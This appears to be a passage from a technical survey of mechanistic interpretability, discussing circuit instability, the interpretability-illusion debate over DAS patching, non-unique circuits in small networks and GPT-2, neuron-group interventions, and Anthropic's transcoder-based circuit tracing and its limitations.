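Better evidence comes from the later-year task in Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, where Méloux and colleagues tried seven combinations of settings, such as the type of EAP and the replacement activations. Six of the resulting circuits disagreed with the model on 19% or 20% of prompts, so they were almost equally good by this measure. Yet one of the six had Jaccard indices of 0.09 to 0.57 with the other five. The lowest value came from a circuit of 10 edges and a circuit of 28 that shared only three edges.

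Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers report how much a circuit changes over at least 100 resampled datasets. They tentatively suggest that a stable circuit should have an average Jaccard index of at least 0.8. They also note that the index treats all edges as equally important, so a circuit with a stable core might score poorly because its less important edges keep changing. More data or better estimates might also remove some of the instability. *Certified Circuits* (Anani, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) addresses instability by keeping only the parts that a search selects consistently across random subsets of the data. This removed a bird neuron from an image classifier's circuit for crocodiles.

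The bird neuron is an example of a spurious cue, and a probe can just as easily learn one from its training examples. A probe's weights can also change from sample to sample without affecting its accuracy. If h1 and h2 both equal x, a probe can read x perfectly with weights of (1, 0), (0, 1) or (½, ½). This is harmless if people use only the probe's output, but misleading if they treat the weights as showing where the model stores x. Learned circuit masks and probes with hidden layers can also vary with the random seed, because both start training from random values. EAP-IG has no random start, so the same data and settings should give the same circuit.

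### Patching that creates a new pathway

In the three-unit network with output 0·h1 + 2·h2 + 1·h3, patching along an equal mix of h1 and h2 changed the output from 3 to 5, although neither unit normally affects it. Makelov and colleagues found a similar effect in GPT-2 small.

They looked for the signal in the IOI circuit that determines which of the two positions the name movers avoid. They used DAS to find one direction carrying this signal in the layer 8 MLP, which Wang and colleagues had not found to contribute significantly, and another in the residual stream just after that layer. They then patched between prompts that differed only in the order of the names, and measured how much the logit difference fell. A fall of more than 100% means that, on average, patching made the wrong name's logit higher than the correct name's.

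| What they patched | MLP | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The direction that DAS found | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The entire activation | −8% | 123.6% |

The disconnected part consists of changes that have no effect on later computation. The MLP has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activations never reach the stream. No direction in the residual stream itself is disconnected from everything, so Makelov and colleagues defined the disconnected part there as whatever the queries of the three name movers don't read.

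Most of the MLP direction's effect depended on its disconnected part. Patching the whole MLP slightly strengthened the model's preference for the correct name, which is hard to explain if the MLP normally passes on the signal. When Makelov and colleagues used an MLP with random weights, DAS found a direction with an even stronger effect. DAS can apparently find such a direction in any MLP between the heads that write the signal and the heads that read it, whatever the MLP has learned.

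One of several objections in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* is that removing the disconnected part can make a genuine direction look bad. In the three-unit network, h3 carries the signal, and everyone accepts it as genuine. But raising h3 by 2 while lowering h2 by 1 leaves the output unchanged, so the h3 direction also has a disconnected part. By the reply's calculation, removing that part leaves only 20% of the patch's effect, so the output would move from 3 to 3.4 instead of to 5.

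That figure depends on a technical choice. Removing part of a direction makes it shorter, and Makelov and colleagues rescale directions to length 1 before patching. Working through both versions gives these outputs:

| Direction | Whole direction | Disconnected part removed | Removed, then rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|
| h3 (genuine) | 5 | 3.4 | 5 |
| Equal mix of h1 and h2 (misleading) | 5 | 3.8 | 5 |

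Without rescaling, both directions lose most of their effect, and the genuine one loses more. With rescaling, neither loses anything. The reply is therefore right that the check can't identify the misleading direction in this network. The check fails because the network is too small, with only one combination of hidden units affecting the output, and not because it rejects only the genuine direction. GPT-2 doesn't have this limitation, and the check gave very different results for its MLP and residual stream.

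The second objection is that the effect is too small. The MLP patch changed the model's answer to the other name in only 4.2% of cases, which, according to the reply, amounts to finding nothing. But the logit difference can fall by half without changing any answers, for example if the probability of the correct name drops from 50.5% to 50.25%. Makelov and colleagues respond that circuits often spread a signal over several parts, so a fall of nearly half from patching one part is substantial. Still, anyone who had judged the direction by how often it changed the answer would have rejected it. The reply reports that repeating the search gave similar results, with the best direction in the MLP changing the answer in about 4% of cases and the best in the residual stream in about 70%.

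Makelov and colleagues had more success changing answers when they patched facts in a larger model, GPT-2 XL, for example to make it place the Eiffel Tower in Rome. The effect again disappeared when they removed the disconnected part. The reply's objection is that Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so patching that direction may only copy over the other prompt's answer. This objection does not apply to the IOI experiment, where they tested the direction on new names and sentence templates.

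The dispute is partly about what to call the effect. Makelov and colleagues accept that the MLP could contain two signals that normally cancel out, and that the patch could change only one of them. They think this is unlikely, because the same would have to be true of nearly every MLP between two communicating parts. On either view, the MLP as a whole does not help GPT-2 choose the right name on ordinary prompts, but a researcher who relied on patching along one direction could have concluded that it does.

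A probe can't create a pathway, because it doesn't change the activations, but it could still mislead someone about this MLP. The disconnected part of the direction clearly separated the two name orders, so a probe would probably detect the order with high accuracy. That accuracy would show that the information is present, but not that the model uses it.

Tracing connections doesn't cause the problem, since DAS traces none. Makelov and colleagues discovered the disconnected part by examining the weights that link the MLP to the residual stream. They recommend using methods like DAS on the residual stream, where an earlier part of the model can't bypass the patch, and then checking which heads write to the direction and which read from it. They found that the S-inhibition heads write the signal to the residual-stream direction, as expected from Wang and colleagues' circuit.

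## Is there only one circuit for a behaviour?

Suppose a network has two hidden units, h1 and h2, which both equal the input x, and x is either 0 or 1. The output is 1 if h1 + h2 ≥ 1 and 0 otherwise. When x = 1, either unit is enough:

| Units left running, with x = 1 | h1 + h2 | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 2 | 1 |
| Only h1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only h2 | 1 | 1 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

A circuit containing only h1 has perfect faithfulness, and so does one containing only h2. Neither includes anything unnecessary, and they share no hidden units. Someone who found one circuit would have no reason to suspect from its score that the other existed. Testing the units one at a time in the full network doesn't reveal them either, because removing just one doesn't change the output. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* describes this as a general weakness of tests that change one thing and watch the output,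 because such tests miss causes when several are each sufficient.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the data could, in principle, narrow it to one possible value. Knowing that a + b = 10, for example, does not identify a. For circuits, identifiability means that exactly one explanation passes the accepted tests.

### Every explanation of a small network

Listing all the possible explanations is feasible for a very small model, but not for a large one. Méloux, Maniu and colleagues did this in 2025 for networks trained on logic gates, and Chen and colleagues treat that work as the closest precedent for their own. One of the networks computed XOR, which is true when exactly one of its two inputs is true.

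One way to explain a network's behaviour is to find a subgraph that reproduces it, then work out what each of the subgraph's units computes. In the XOR network, researchers found 85 subgraphs that reproduced the behaviour perfectly. On average, each had 535.8 interpretations that fitted its activations, which makes about 45,500 combinations of circuit and interpretation.

The 85 circuits are different sets of connections, so they differ in more than how we label their units' values. Differences between interpretations can be trivial when only the labels change. Suppose one unit is 1 when at least one input is true, another is 1 when both are, and the output is the first minus the second. We could describe the output as "at least one, but not both". If we instead treat a 0 in the first unit as meaning "true", that unit detects that no input is true, and we would describe the same output as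 "neither none nor both".

The second direction starts with an algorithm and looks for places in the network that could hold its variables. XOR has several algorithms. One calculates OR and AND, and returns true if OR is true and AND is false. Another calculates "a but not b" and "b but not a", and returns true if either is true. The two always give the same output, but changing one of their intermediate variables can give different results. XOR is true on the inputs (0, 1). Copying in the value of AND from a run on (1, 1) changes the first algorithm's answer to false, while copying in "a but not b" from the same run leaves the second algorithm's answer true.

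Researchers call such a swap an interchange intervention, and they score a proposed location by its interchange intervention accuracy:

IIA = swaps where the network's output matches the algorithm's / all swaps tested

The small true-or-false network described earlier has an IIA of 81.25%. In the XOR network, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues found 159 mappings from an algorithm's variables to parts of the network that each had an IIA of 100%. More than one algorithm reached 100%, and a single algorithm could do so at more than one location.

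Like DAS, this second search looks for a group of units, or a subspace of the activations, that behaves like a variable. It doesn't trace connections, so by the definition used here it is an activation-level method. The lack of a unique answer is therefore a problem for activation-level methods too, not just for circuits.

Larger networks generally had more valid explanations. We would expect this from the threshold network. If it had ten identical units instead of two, any one of them, or any combination, would be enough, giving 1,023 valid explanations. Training one network on several gates generally reduced the number of explanations, presumably because it left less spare capacity, but it did not make them unique.

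### Maps that do the work themselves

The search from algorithm to network has a further problem when it allows more complicated locations. DAS rotates an activation, swaps some of the resulting coordinates with those from another run, and rotates the result back. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, considered what happens if any reversible function φ can replace the rotation. For an activation h and another run's activation h′, the patched activation is

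φ⁻¹(some coordinates of φ(h′), the remaining coordinates of φ(h))

They proved that, with no limit on φ, any network matches any algorithm that gives the same outputs, under fairly weak assumptions, mainly that different inputs produce different activations and that the activations can produce every possible output. To see roughly why, suppose we want to show that a network adding three numbers first computes x + y. Because each input produces a distinct activation, a flexible enough φ can act as a lookup table that recovers x, y and z, calculates x + y, and puts the result in one coordinate. After the swap, φ⁻¹ can supply an activation that leads to the required total, so the network passes the test even though φ did the addition.

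Sutter and colleagues also trained such maps on language models with random weights, which cannot do the IOI task, and reached an IIA of 100% on it. The maps also worked on the smallest trained Pythia models, which can't do the task either. Hewitt and Liang found something similar when a large enough probe learned random tags, but Sutter and colleagues' test involves an intervention, which usually counts as stronger evidence.

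The theorem does not apply if φ is restricted to linear functions, but this restriction only helps if models store the relevant information linearly, and there is evidence that they do not always. A linear search can also mislead, as Makelov and colleagues showed when DAS found an effective direction in an MLP with random weights. Sutter and colleagues needed simpler maps to reach a perfect score as training progressed. This partly addresses the problem, because it means the map's complexity carries some information about the model, but nobody has a principled rule for trading complexity off against accuracy.

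### Two circuits in GPT-2

Small logic networks could be unusual, so Chen and colleagues looked for multiple circuits in GPT-2 small. They found one circuit with DiscoGP, then searched again with a penalty on every edge in that circuit.

| | Circuit A | Circuit B |
|---|---|---|
| Edges | 1,158 | 1,289 |
| Accuracy on IOI, running alone | 100% | 100% |
| Accuracy of the rest of the model | 46.2% | 45.8% |

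The circuits share 96 of the 2,351 edges that appear in at least one of them, an overlap of 4.1%. Two random selections of these sizes would share about 46 edges, roughly half as many. On the other tasks, which involved grammar and Python documentation, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5.1% to 11.0%, and every circuit was at least 91% accurate.

The two IOI circuits overlap more in their nodes (64.2%) than in their edges. But each circuit uses around 70% of all the nodes, and two random selections of that size would already overlap by about 54%. The circuits differ mostly in how they connect the nodes.

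The penalty accounts for much of the disagreement. Without it, two searches that differed only in their random starting point found IOI circuits of 897 and 971 edges. The circuits shared 292 edges, which is 18.5% of the edges found in either one and about 11 times as many as chance would give. So the search tends to select certain edges, though it can find a working circuit without most of them.

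Chen and colleagues then ran 20 searches with the penalty. Of the 7,382 edges that appeared in at least one circuit, only 11 appeared in all 20. They take this as evidence that the circuits do not converge on a common core. But the number of edges common to every circuit cannot rise as circuits are added, and 20 random selections, each of about 3% of the edges, would almost certainly have none in common. The 11 shared edges could also do the task alone with over 90% accuracy, so the circuits seem to share a small core to which many different edges can be added.

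The pattern also appeared in Pythia-160M, where 20 IOI circuits shared 39 of 11,470 edges. Those circuits averaged only about 80% accuracy, so they are weaker candidates for explaining the model.

### Did the search find these circuits or build them?

The search may have created these circuits itself, an objection that applies to any method that learns a mask. Chen and colleagues argue instead that the alternative circuits are already active during normal operation. Part of their evidence is that removing either circuit leaves the rest of the model performing close to chance (last row of the table above).

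That result is hard to reconcile with two independent mechanisms. Removing circuit A leaves 1,193 of circuit B's 1,289 edges in place, yet the model fails, so B does not simply keep doing the task within the model. B may depend on the 96 edges it shares with A, or other parts of the model may interfere with B once A is gone. The low accuracy is also partly a product of the method, because the search explicitly rewarded masks whose removal reduced the model to chance accuracy.

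A better test is whether circuits still differ when they have to match the model more closely. Chen and colleagues tried this with Edge Pruning, another mask-learning method. They compared circuits that only had to get the task right with circuits that had to match the full model's probabilities for every possible next token.

| What the search rewarded on IOI | Average edges | Edges in every circuit | Lowest overlap between two circuits | Accuracy |
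|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 320 | 35 | 6.4% | 98.7% |
| Matching the model's probabilities | 499 | 226 | 34.0% | 97.0% |

Chen and colleagues suggest that the second version looks more stable because it also keeps edges unrelated to IOI. They may be right, but we would also expect this result if many of the circuits in the first version were shortcuts that qualify only when the search is for correct answers. In either case, a circuit that departs from the model's own probabilities is a worse candidate for someone verifying the model.

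Matching the probabilities doesn't produce a unique circuit either. An overlap of 34% means that two circuits of equal size share about half their edges. ACDC, which learns no mask, gave a similar result when Chen and colleagues changed only the order in which it visited the heads within each layer. When ACDC replaced activations with those from other prompts, the circuits had 353 edges on average, and 174 of these were in every circuit. When it replaced activations with zeros, the circuits were six times as large, but only 302 edges were in all of them.

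The objection therefore explains part of the disagreement, probably including the most extreme cases, but not all of it.

### A circuit with three edges

Starting from the 11 shared edges, Chen and colleagues searched for the smallest circuit that could still do the task. They found one with three edges, which form a single path:

input → first MLP → value input of head 10.7 → output

On its own, it chose the right name 86.7% of the time, even though head 10.7 is one of the negative name movers, which lower the score of the name they attend to.

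The wiring suggests how the same head could help here. The circuit has no edges into the head's queries or keys, so it can't direct the head's attention, which is presumably spread evenly. "John" appears twice in the sentence and "Mary" once. If the head lowers a name's score by one unit for each appearance, "John" loses two units and "Mary" loses one, leaving "Mary" with the higher score. The circuit would then do the task by counting names with a head that normally works against the correct answer. If so, this is a clear example of a search building a solution that the model does not use.

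Removing any one of the edges from the full model breaks the path, but accuracy stays above 99%, so the full model doesn't need this path. Removing any two lowers accuracy to about 31%, which is worse than guessing. Since the first cut already broke the path, the drop after the second must involve other routes that pass through the same parts.

Chen and colleagues also searched for circuits that avoided all three edges. They found no good ones for IOI as a whole, but found some when they used only sentences with the names in one order. They conclude that the three edges are not essential. However, fixing the order makes the task easier. In sentences like "Mary and John … John gave a drink to", the answer is always the first name, so a circuit can succeed by using position alone, without detecting that a name is repeated.

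### Why duplicates might be common

Chen and colleagues support their experiments with a counting argument. Suppose each edge e adds a fixed list of numbers s_e to the model's output scores, so that a circuit's effect is roughly a sum:

effect of circuit = s₁ + s₂ + s₃ + …

If there are more possible circuits than distinguishable sums, some circuits must have the same effect. For example, there are 184,756 ways to choose a circuit of 10 edges from 20. If the rounded scores could take only 1,000 combinations of values, at least 185 of these circuits would share the same combination. If enough circuits share a combination, two of them must also have few edges in common.

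This counting argument is a good reason to expect duplicate circuits when a behaviour involves few outputs and the model has many parts. It proves less about a real dataset, because the number of possible score combinations grows exponentially with the number of prompts. The version of the graph used in the proof has one edge for each head and MLP. GPT-2 small has 156 of these edges, so it has at most 2¹⁵⁶ circuits. Even if each score can take only two values, recording two scores on each of 78 prompts gives 2¹⁵⁶ combinations, so counting no longer guarantees that two circuits will have the same scores.

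The argument also shows only that two circuits match each other. It is an additional assumption that they match the full model, and another that the effects of edges add. The case for multiple circuits in GPT-2 therefore depends on the experiments.

### The Lion King neurons

The same question arises when researchers intervene on a group of neurons instead of a whole circuit. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) describes a demonstration by the interpretability company Goodfire in which the model Qwen3-32B answered a riddle about *The Lion King* with "Scar". Goodfire then removed 18 neurons selected from an attribution graph, a map of how parts of a model influenced one another on a single prompt. The model then answered "Simba", and the probability of "Scar" was 0.24. Removing 18 random neurons from the same layers left the probability of "Scar" at 0.91.

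The experiment shows that the group matters, but not whether all 18 neurons are necessary or whether others would have worked as well. Yavuz investigated this in smaller models with groups of 12 neurons. Each group has only 2¹² = 4,096 subsets, few enough to test them all. Yavuz measured the margin, which is the score of the correct answer minus the score of a chosen wrong one.

The first experiment used Qwen3-0.6B and ten questions about capital cities, each with two options. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the margin between the options by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The selected neurons' effects were almost exactly additive, and zeroing the same group also reduced the margin on rephrased questions and on ten new ones. In eight of the ten original questions, two subsets with no shared neurons could each produce half of the full effect.

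Replacing the neurons' activations with those from a different capital question had almost no effect, so the results above are weak evidence that the neurons store facts about capitals. The neurons had nearly the same values on every question, typically varying by 0.12 around a magnitude of 2.53. Setting them to zero removed a constant that the model needed, and there was no sign that it removed anything about Paris in particular. Random neurons are a poor control for mistaking such a constant for a stored fact, because most of them don't supply an important constant.

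For the second experiment, which was closer to the Lion King riddle, Yavuz wrote 20 questions that require two steps, such as who killed the father of the film's main character. The model has to identify Simba and then Scar. For each question that a model could answer, Yavuz patched 12 selected neurons with their values from the first step alone ("Who is the main character of The Lion King?") and checked whether the model then preferred the intermediate answer (here, Simba).

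| Model | Questions tested | Answers changed by patching | Neurons in the smallest sufficient subset | Changed answers with two disjoint sufficient subsets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 1 to 6 | 3 of 10 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 1 to 8 | 7 of 10 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 1 to 7 | 7 of 8 |

Patching 12 random neurons never changed an answer. For the Lion King question, the smallest sufficient subsets had four, eight and seven neurons. The groups also worked on rephrasings of their own question but had little effect on other questions. This suggests that these neurons, unlike those in the first experiment, were related to the question's content.

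Part of the effect still came from general disruption. Patching in values from an unrelated two-step question typically removed 85% to 92% of the margin, even though those values contained nothing about Simba. Patching from the matching first step did more, because it raised the intermediate answer's score as well as lowering the correct answer's.

Disjoint subsets were more common when the model was less certain. They existed for 13 of 15 questions with a margin below 4, but only 4 of 13 with a larger margin. Yavuz chose this cutoff after seeing some of the data, and the questions differ in other ways, but simple arithmetic would produce the pattern. Suppose four neurons each lower the margin by 2. If the margin starts at 3, any two of them reverse the answer, so the four split into two disjoint pairs that each suffice. If it starts at 5, reversing the answer takes three neurons, and any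 two groups of three must overlap.

In this example, all four neurons contribute in the same way, and the mechanism is the same in both cases. Two disjoint subsets that each reverse an answer therefore aren't evidence of two mechanisms, because they may be two halves of one mechanism, each large enough to cross the threshold.

The study is small, with models of at most 1.7 billion parameters and interventions only at the last token of the prompt. Yavuz tested the disjoint subsets by their effect on the margin, without having the model write out an answer. Yavuz did have the model write out answers for four subsets on the Lion King question, and all four produced "Simba", but they all contained the same two neurons. Yavuz also did not test Goodfire's own 18 neurons, which may be less replaceable.

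### Backups and duplicates

All these results may reflect something true about the model. Neural networks contain backups, such as GPT-2's backup name movers. McGrath and colleagues have since described a broader "hydra effect", in which later parts of a model compensate when a head or layer is removed. If a model has several ways to do something, a method that identified only one would be wrong.

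Backups differ from the duplicates in the threshold network, however. Suppose h1 = x, the output is h1 + h2, and

h2 = max(0, x − h1)

When x = 3, h1 is 3 and h2 is 0, so h1 alone produces the output. Setting h1 to zero makes h2 rise to 3, and the output does not change. In the threshold network, both units were active before any intervention. Reading the activations on an ordinary run distinguishes the two cases, which a circuit's faithfulness score can't do. But only an intervention on h1 would show that h2 is a backup, because h2 is zero on every ordinary input.

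Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits are duplicates rather than backups. To establish this, they would need to show that both circuits contribute to the answer when the whole model runs normally. High accuracy from each circuit alone is not enough, as the three-edge circuit illustrates.

Alternatively, the circuits may look distinct but carry out the same computation. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* with a copying task, in which a model sees A B C D and later A B C, and should continue with D. They divided the vocabulary into four bands by token frequency and added a mixed condition. They ran ACDC three times for each condition in five Pythia models, producing 75 circuits.

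The circuits differed between frequency bands, and those for rare tokens were larger. The model still seems to copy rare and common words by the same mechanism, though comparing the circuits' edges alone might have suggested otherwise. Edges that appeared only in one band's circuit also improved performance on the others, and a core that most bands shared recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Swapping internal representations between bands worked, as expected if those representations play the same role. Repeated searches within a single band also gave different circuits that did the same job.

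By contrast, some circuits failed on each other's prompts in the variants of IOI and entity binding that Rai and colleagues studied. Researchers can tell the two situations apart by testing each circuit on the other's prompts, but not by comparing lists of edges.

The test has to keep only the edges that the search selected. Many studies instead keep every outgoing edge of any node in the circuit, even if the search selected only one of them. Bayat Makou and colleagues found that the extra edges raised accuracy by as much as 0.85, where 1 is perfect, and made nearly all the circuits look equally good.

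### When uniqueness matters

Méloux, Maniu and colleagues suggest that uniqueness may be unnecessary if the aim is to predict or change a model's behaviour. In the threshold network, either one-unit circuit predicts the output correctly for both values of x. Someone who only wants a model to answer "Simba" can use whichever group of neurons works.

This defence is weaker when the aim is to prevent a behaviour. Someone who knew only about h1 could set it to zero and expect the output to stop, but h2 would keep it going. Predictions also become unreliable when conditions change. If h2 stopped responding to some new type of input, someone who knew only about h2 would wrongly expect the output to fail. Finding one of several circuits is evidence that its connections can produce refusals, but not that blocking them would stop refusals.

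Stricter criteria can remove some of the ambiguity. Both one-unit circuits in the threshold network fail the completeness test that Wang and colleagues proposed. The circuit with both units passes that test and their version of the minimality test, and it is the only circuit in this network that passes both.

Interventions can also help to choose between candidate circuits that give the same outputs. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, part of a series on small networks, reports that interventions helped to show which of several subcircuits was the better explanation, then uses counterfactual tests to look for a more definite answer. In a large model, the main obstacle is the number of measurements such tests require. Each of Yavuz's 12-neuron groups required 4,096 measurements per question, and a 40-neuron group would require about a trillion.

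## Do circuits depend on the features they are drawn in?

Most of the circuits described so far use whole attention heads and MLPs as nodes. These are coarse units, because a single MLP contains thousands of neurons and does many unrelated jobs. A finer circuit could use individual neurons, but a neuron may also be polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated concepts. The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis behind SAEs, which holds that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own combination of neurons.

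Suppose two neurons represent three concepts:

| Topic of the text | h1 | h2 |
|---|---|---|
| Football | 1 | 0 |
| France | 0 | 1 |
| Cheese | 1 | 1 |

A later unit computes max(0, h1 + h2 − 1), which is 1 for cheese and 0 for football or France alone. The unit also activates when football and France appear together, so it works well only if French football is rare in the model's inputs.

A circuit for answers about cheese would contain h1 and h2, neither of which is specific to cheese. Researchers therefore often train a dictionary of features, such as an SAE, and use the features as nodes. With one feature per concept, the circuit would have a single node for cheese. But if the dictionary had no cheese feature, it would represent (1, 1) as football plus France, and the circuit would trace answers about cheese to those two features. A faithfulness test would not reveal the mistake, because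 the two features add up to exactly the right activation.

### Anthropic's circuit tracing

Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, developed the best-known method for drawing circuits in learned features, and applied it to an 18-layer research model and to Claude 3.5 Haiku. The method has six steps:

1. Train transcoders to imitate the model's MLPs.
2. Replace the MLPs with the transcoders to make a replacement model.
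3. For one prompt, freeze the attention patterns and add the transcoders' errors back in.
4. Calculate how strongly each active feature contributes to later features and to the output.
5. Prune the resulting attribution graph.
6. Test the graph by changing features in the original model.

A transcoder resembles an SAE, except that it predicts an MLP's output from the MLP's input:

z = f(W₁h + b₁)

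MLP output ≈ W₂z + b₂

Here h is the MLP's input, z lists the feature strengths, and f sets the weak ones to zero. The transcoder has an advantage over an SAE because it replaces the MLP's nonlinear calculation, which would otherwise make one feature's effect on another across the MLP depend on whatever else was active.

Ameisen and colleagues used *cross-layer* transcoders, in which a feature reads from one layer and contributes to the predicted MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. The largest transcoder for the research model had 10 million features, with an average of 88 active on each token and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. The largest for Haiku had 30 million features, with an average of 235 active on each token and an error of about 21.7%.

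The replacement model for the 18-layer model chose the same next token as the original in 50% of cases. The test left out tokens that the original got wrong or predicted with more than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text may be higher. Still, a model that agrees half the time is a poor substitute for the original, partly because errors accumulate from layer to layer.

Step 3 removes the disagreement for one prompt. If an MLP outputs 10 and the transcoders predict 8, an *error node* supplies the missing 2. The corrected model then matches the original exactly, but this is not evidence that the features are right, because the match would be just as exact if a transcoder always predicted 0 and the error node supplied all 10.

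Freezing attention makes the remaining calculation simple. The edge from one feature to another is

edge = strength of the first feature × connection weight

and a feature's input is the sum of its incoming edges. A feature with strength 3 and a connection weight of 0.5 contributes 1.5, for example. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. To prune them, the researchers ignore signs, rescale the edges into each node so that they sum to 1, and store them in a matrix A. They then add up the paths of every length:

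total influence = A + A² + A³ + …

Pruning keeps the nodes responsible for about 80% of the influence on the output. This typically leaves a tenth of the nodes and a five-hundredth of the edges.

In a representative graph for the research model, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced to the prompt. The other 39% started at error nodes, which have no inputs and no interpretation. With a separate transcoder for each layer, only 37% could be traced to the prompt.

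### Testing a graph for addition

Haiku's graph for "36+59=" has several parallel paths. In one, features for numbers ending in 6 and for numbers ending in 9 activate a "6 + 9" feature, which activates features for sums ending in 5. Other paths estimate the size of the sum. Features near the output combine the last digit with the estimate to give 95.

To test this, Ameisen and colleagues reversed the sign of some features' strengths in the original model. Reversing the "ends in 6" features suppressed the last-digit path but left the size path mostly intact. The model answered 98, as if it had added 9 to 9 in the last column. By the same logic, reversing the "ends in 9" features should have made the model add 6 to 6 and answer 92, but it answered 91. The experiment therefore supports the separation into two kinds of path better than it supports an exact account of the arithmetic.

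Interventions like these are also a weaker test than they seem. Suppose that in a graph, feature A activates B, and B activates C. With attention frozen, suppressing A is almost certain to weaken B, because the researchers calculated the edge from the same weights through which A affects B. Only the effects on C and on the answer really test the graph. The researchers also chose the range of layers where an intervention had the largest effect, and often had to push features to negative values to change the output.

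In a broader test across 20 prompts, one feature's influence on another in the graph had a correlation of 0.72 with the measured effect of ablating the first feature. When the researchers made the same change to the original model and the corrected replacement, the two responded similarly one layer later (a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction), but their responses diverged considerably over later layers. A graph is therefore more trustworthy about neighbouring steps than about a long chain.

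### Different features, different graphs

The choice of dictionary can change the circuit even when the model and prompt stay the same. Given "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the research model should answer "Denmark". With a separate transcoder for each layer, the graph contained a seven-step path consisting only of Copenhagen features. With a cross-layer transcoder, the graph collapsed these into features in the first layer. This graph is easier to read, but it hides a chain in which Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforce each other. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that if the model does contain this chain, the simpler graph misrepresents it.

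The circuit also depends on the size of the dictionary. The researchers wrote 12 prompts that Haiku completes with "during" and found no "say 'during'" feature active on all of them. Features became more specific as the dictionary grew. The researchers grouped related features by hand to make the circuit readable, so the final diagram also depends on their judgment about which features belong together.

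Wrong labels are another source of error. The team at first mistook a "6 + 9" feature for one that detects any sum ending in 5, because they were judging only from ordinary text. They could tell the two apart with a sum such as 7 + 8, which would activate only a feature for sums ending in 5, and they could check every pair of numbers from 0 to 99. A feature that seems to detect harmful requests can't be checked this way, because nobody can list every harmful request.

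The researchers estimated that the graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. One failure involved a request for password-stealing software, written with scrambled spelling and capital letters. Haiku refused, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled text were error nodes, so the graph could not show where the refusal came from. Transcoders learn from typical text, so they are likely to be least accurate on strange prompts. This is a serious weakness for verification, since strange prompts are often the ones people most want to check.

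### Adding attention

Freezing attention leaves out why the model attended to a particular token. If a text mentions "Aunt Sally" and later repeats "Aunt", the model should predict "Sally". Haiku's graph for such a prompt links the earlier "Sally" directly to the answer. It does not show that the model attended to "Sally" because "Aunt" came before it, which is the main step in the induction circuit described earlier.

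Attention can be included, at a cost. A head's attention score is the product of a query and a key, and each of these is a sum of contributions from features. If the query is q₁ + q₂ and the key is k₁ + k₂, then

score = q₁·k₁ + q₁·k₂ + q₂·k₁ + q₂·k₂

Each term belongs to a pair of features, so 100 active features at each position produce 10,000 terms. Kamath and colleagues extended the method along these lines in 2025. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) says the extension made progress on explaining attention patterns but usually did not produce a simple circuit, because the computation was spread across many heads.

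Attribution graphs are now much easier to make. Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025) released *circuit-tracer*, software that produces them for models with up to 14 billion parameters, although its graphs still often miss features that affect attention. Neuronpedia, a website for exploring features and circuits, hosts replications and extensions by researchers from five organisations, including Anthropic, EleutherAI and Google DeepMind.

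### Drawing circuits in neurons

Researchers can avoid a dictionary's errors by drawing circuits in neurons instead. Ameisen and colleagues found that transcoders gave better graphs than neurons, but they selected neurons by how active each one was. Arora and colleagues, most of them at the research organisation Transluce, argue that this comparison was unfair because researchers should select neurons by their effect on the output.

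Other studies had compared SAE features with the individual numbers in an MLP's output. Arora and colleagues instead used the neurons between the MLP's two matrices and needed only about a hundredth as many nodes. This is probably because the MLP applies its nonlinear function separately to each neuron but not to each output number, which makes individual neurons more likely to have distinct roles.

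They also estimated each neuron's effect with a different method, RelP, which replaces the model's nonlinear operations with linear ones when calculating gradients. It needs one backward pass, where their version of integrated gradients needed ten. They tested it on subject–verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B, such as whether the model continues "The parents" with "are" or "is". About 200 neurons scored nearly perfectly on faithfulness and on removing the circuit, about as well as SAE features. Because neurons are part of the model, these circuits have no error nodes.

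When the researchers selected edges as well as neurons, they needed around 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness. A diagram with that many connections is too large to read, unlike a list of 200 neurons. RelP also holds attention patterns fixed, so it doesn't explain them.

A better argument for neurons is that they reproduced a result from transcoders. When Haiku was asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, its transcoder features suggested that it first identifies Texas and then Austin. Arora and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B Instruct a similar question and found 257 influential neurons. They picked out 23 with especially meaningful descriptions, which fell into the same six groups that Anthropic had described, such as "Texas" and "say a capital". Scaling the neurons' activations changed the model's top answer for five of the six groups. For instance, suppressing the Texas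 group made the model name the capitals of other states.

This suggests that the two-step pattern is not just a product of transcoders, since it appeared in a different model without them. The match between the groups is weaker evidence, because the researchers already knew Anthropic's categories when they chose 23 of the 257 neurons. The interventions are less affected by this problem. In most of 50 similar questions, changing a single "say a capital" neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

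### Are neurons already clean?

In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata (2026) goes further and argues that researchers misread the main evidence for superposition. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire, helped produce some of that evidence. The most famous example is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Cammarata now thinks it detects a V shape that the two have in common. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* reports that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect.

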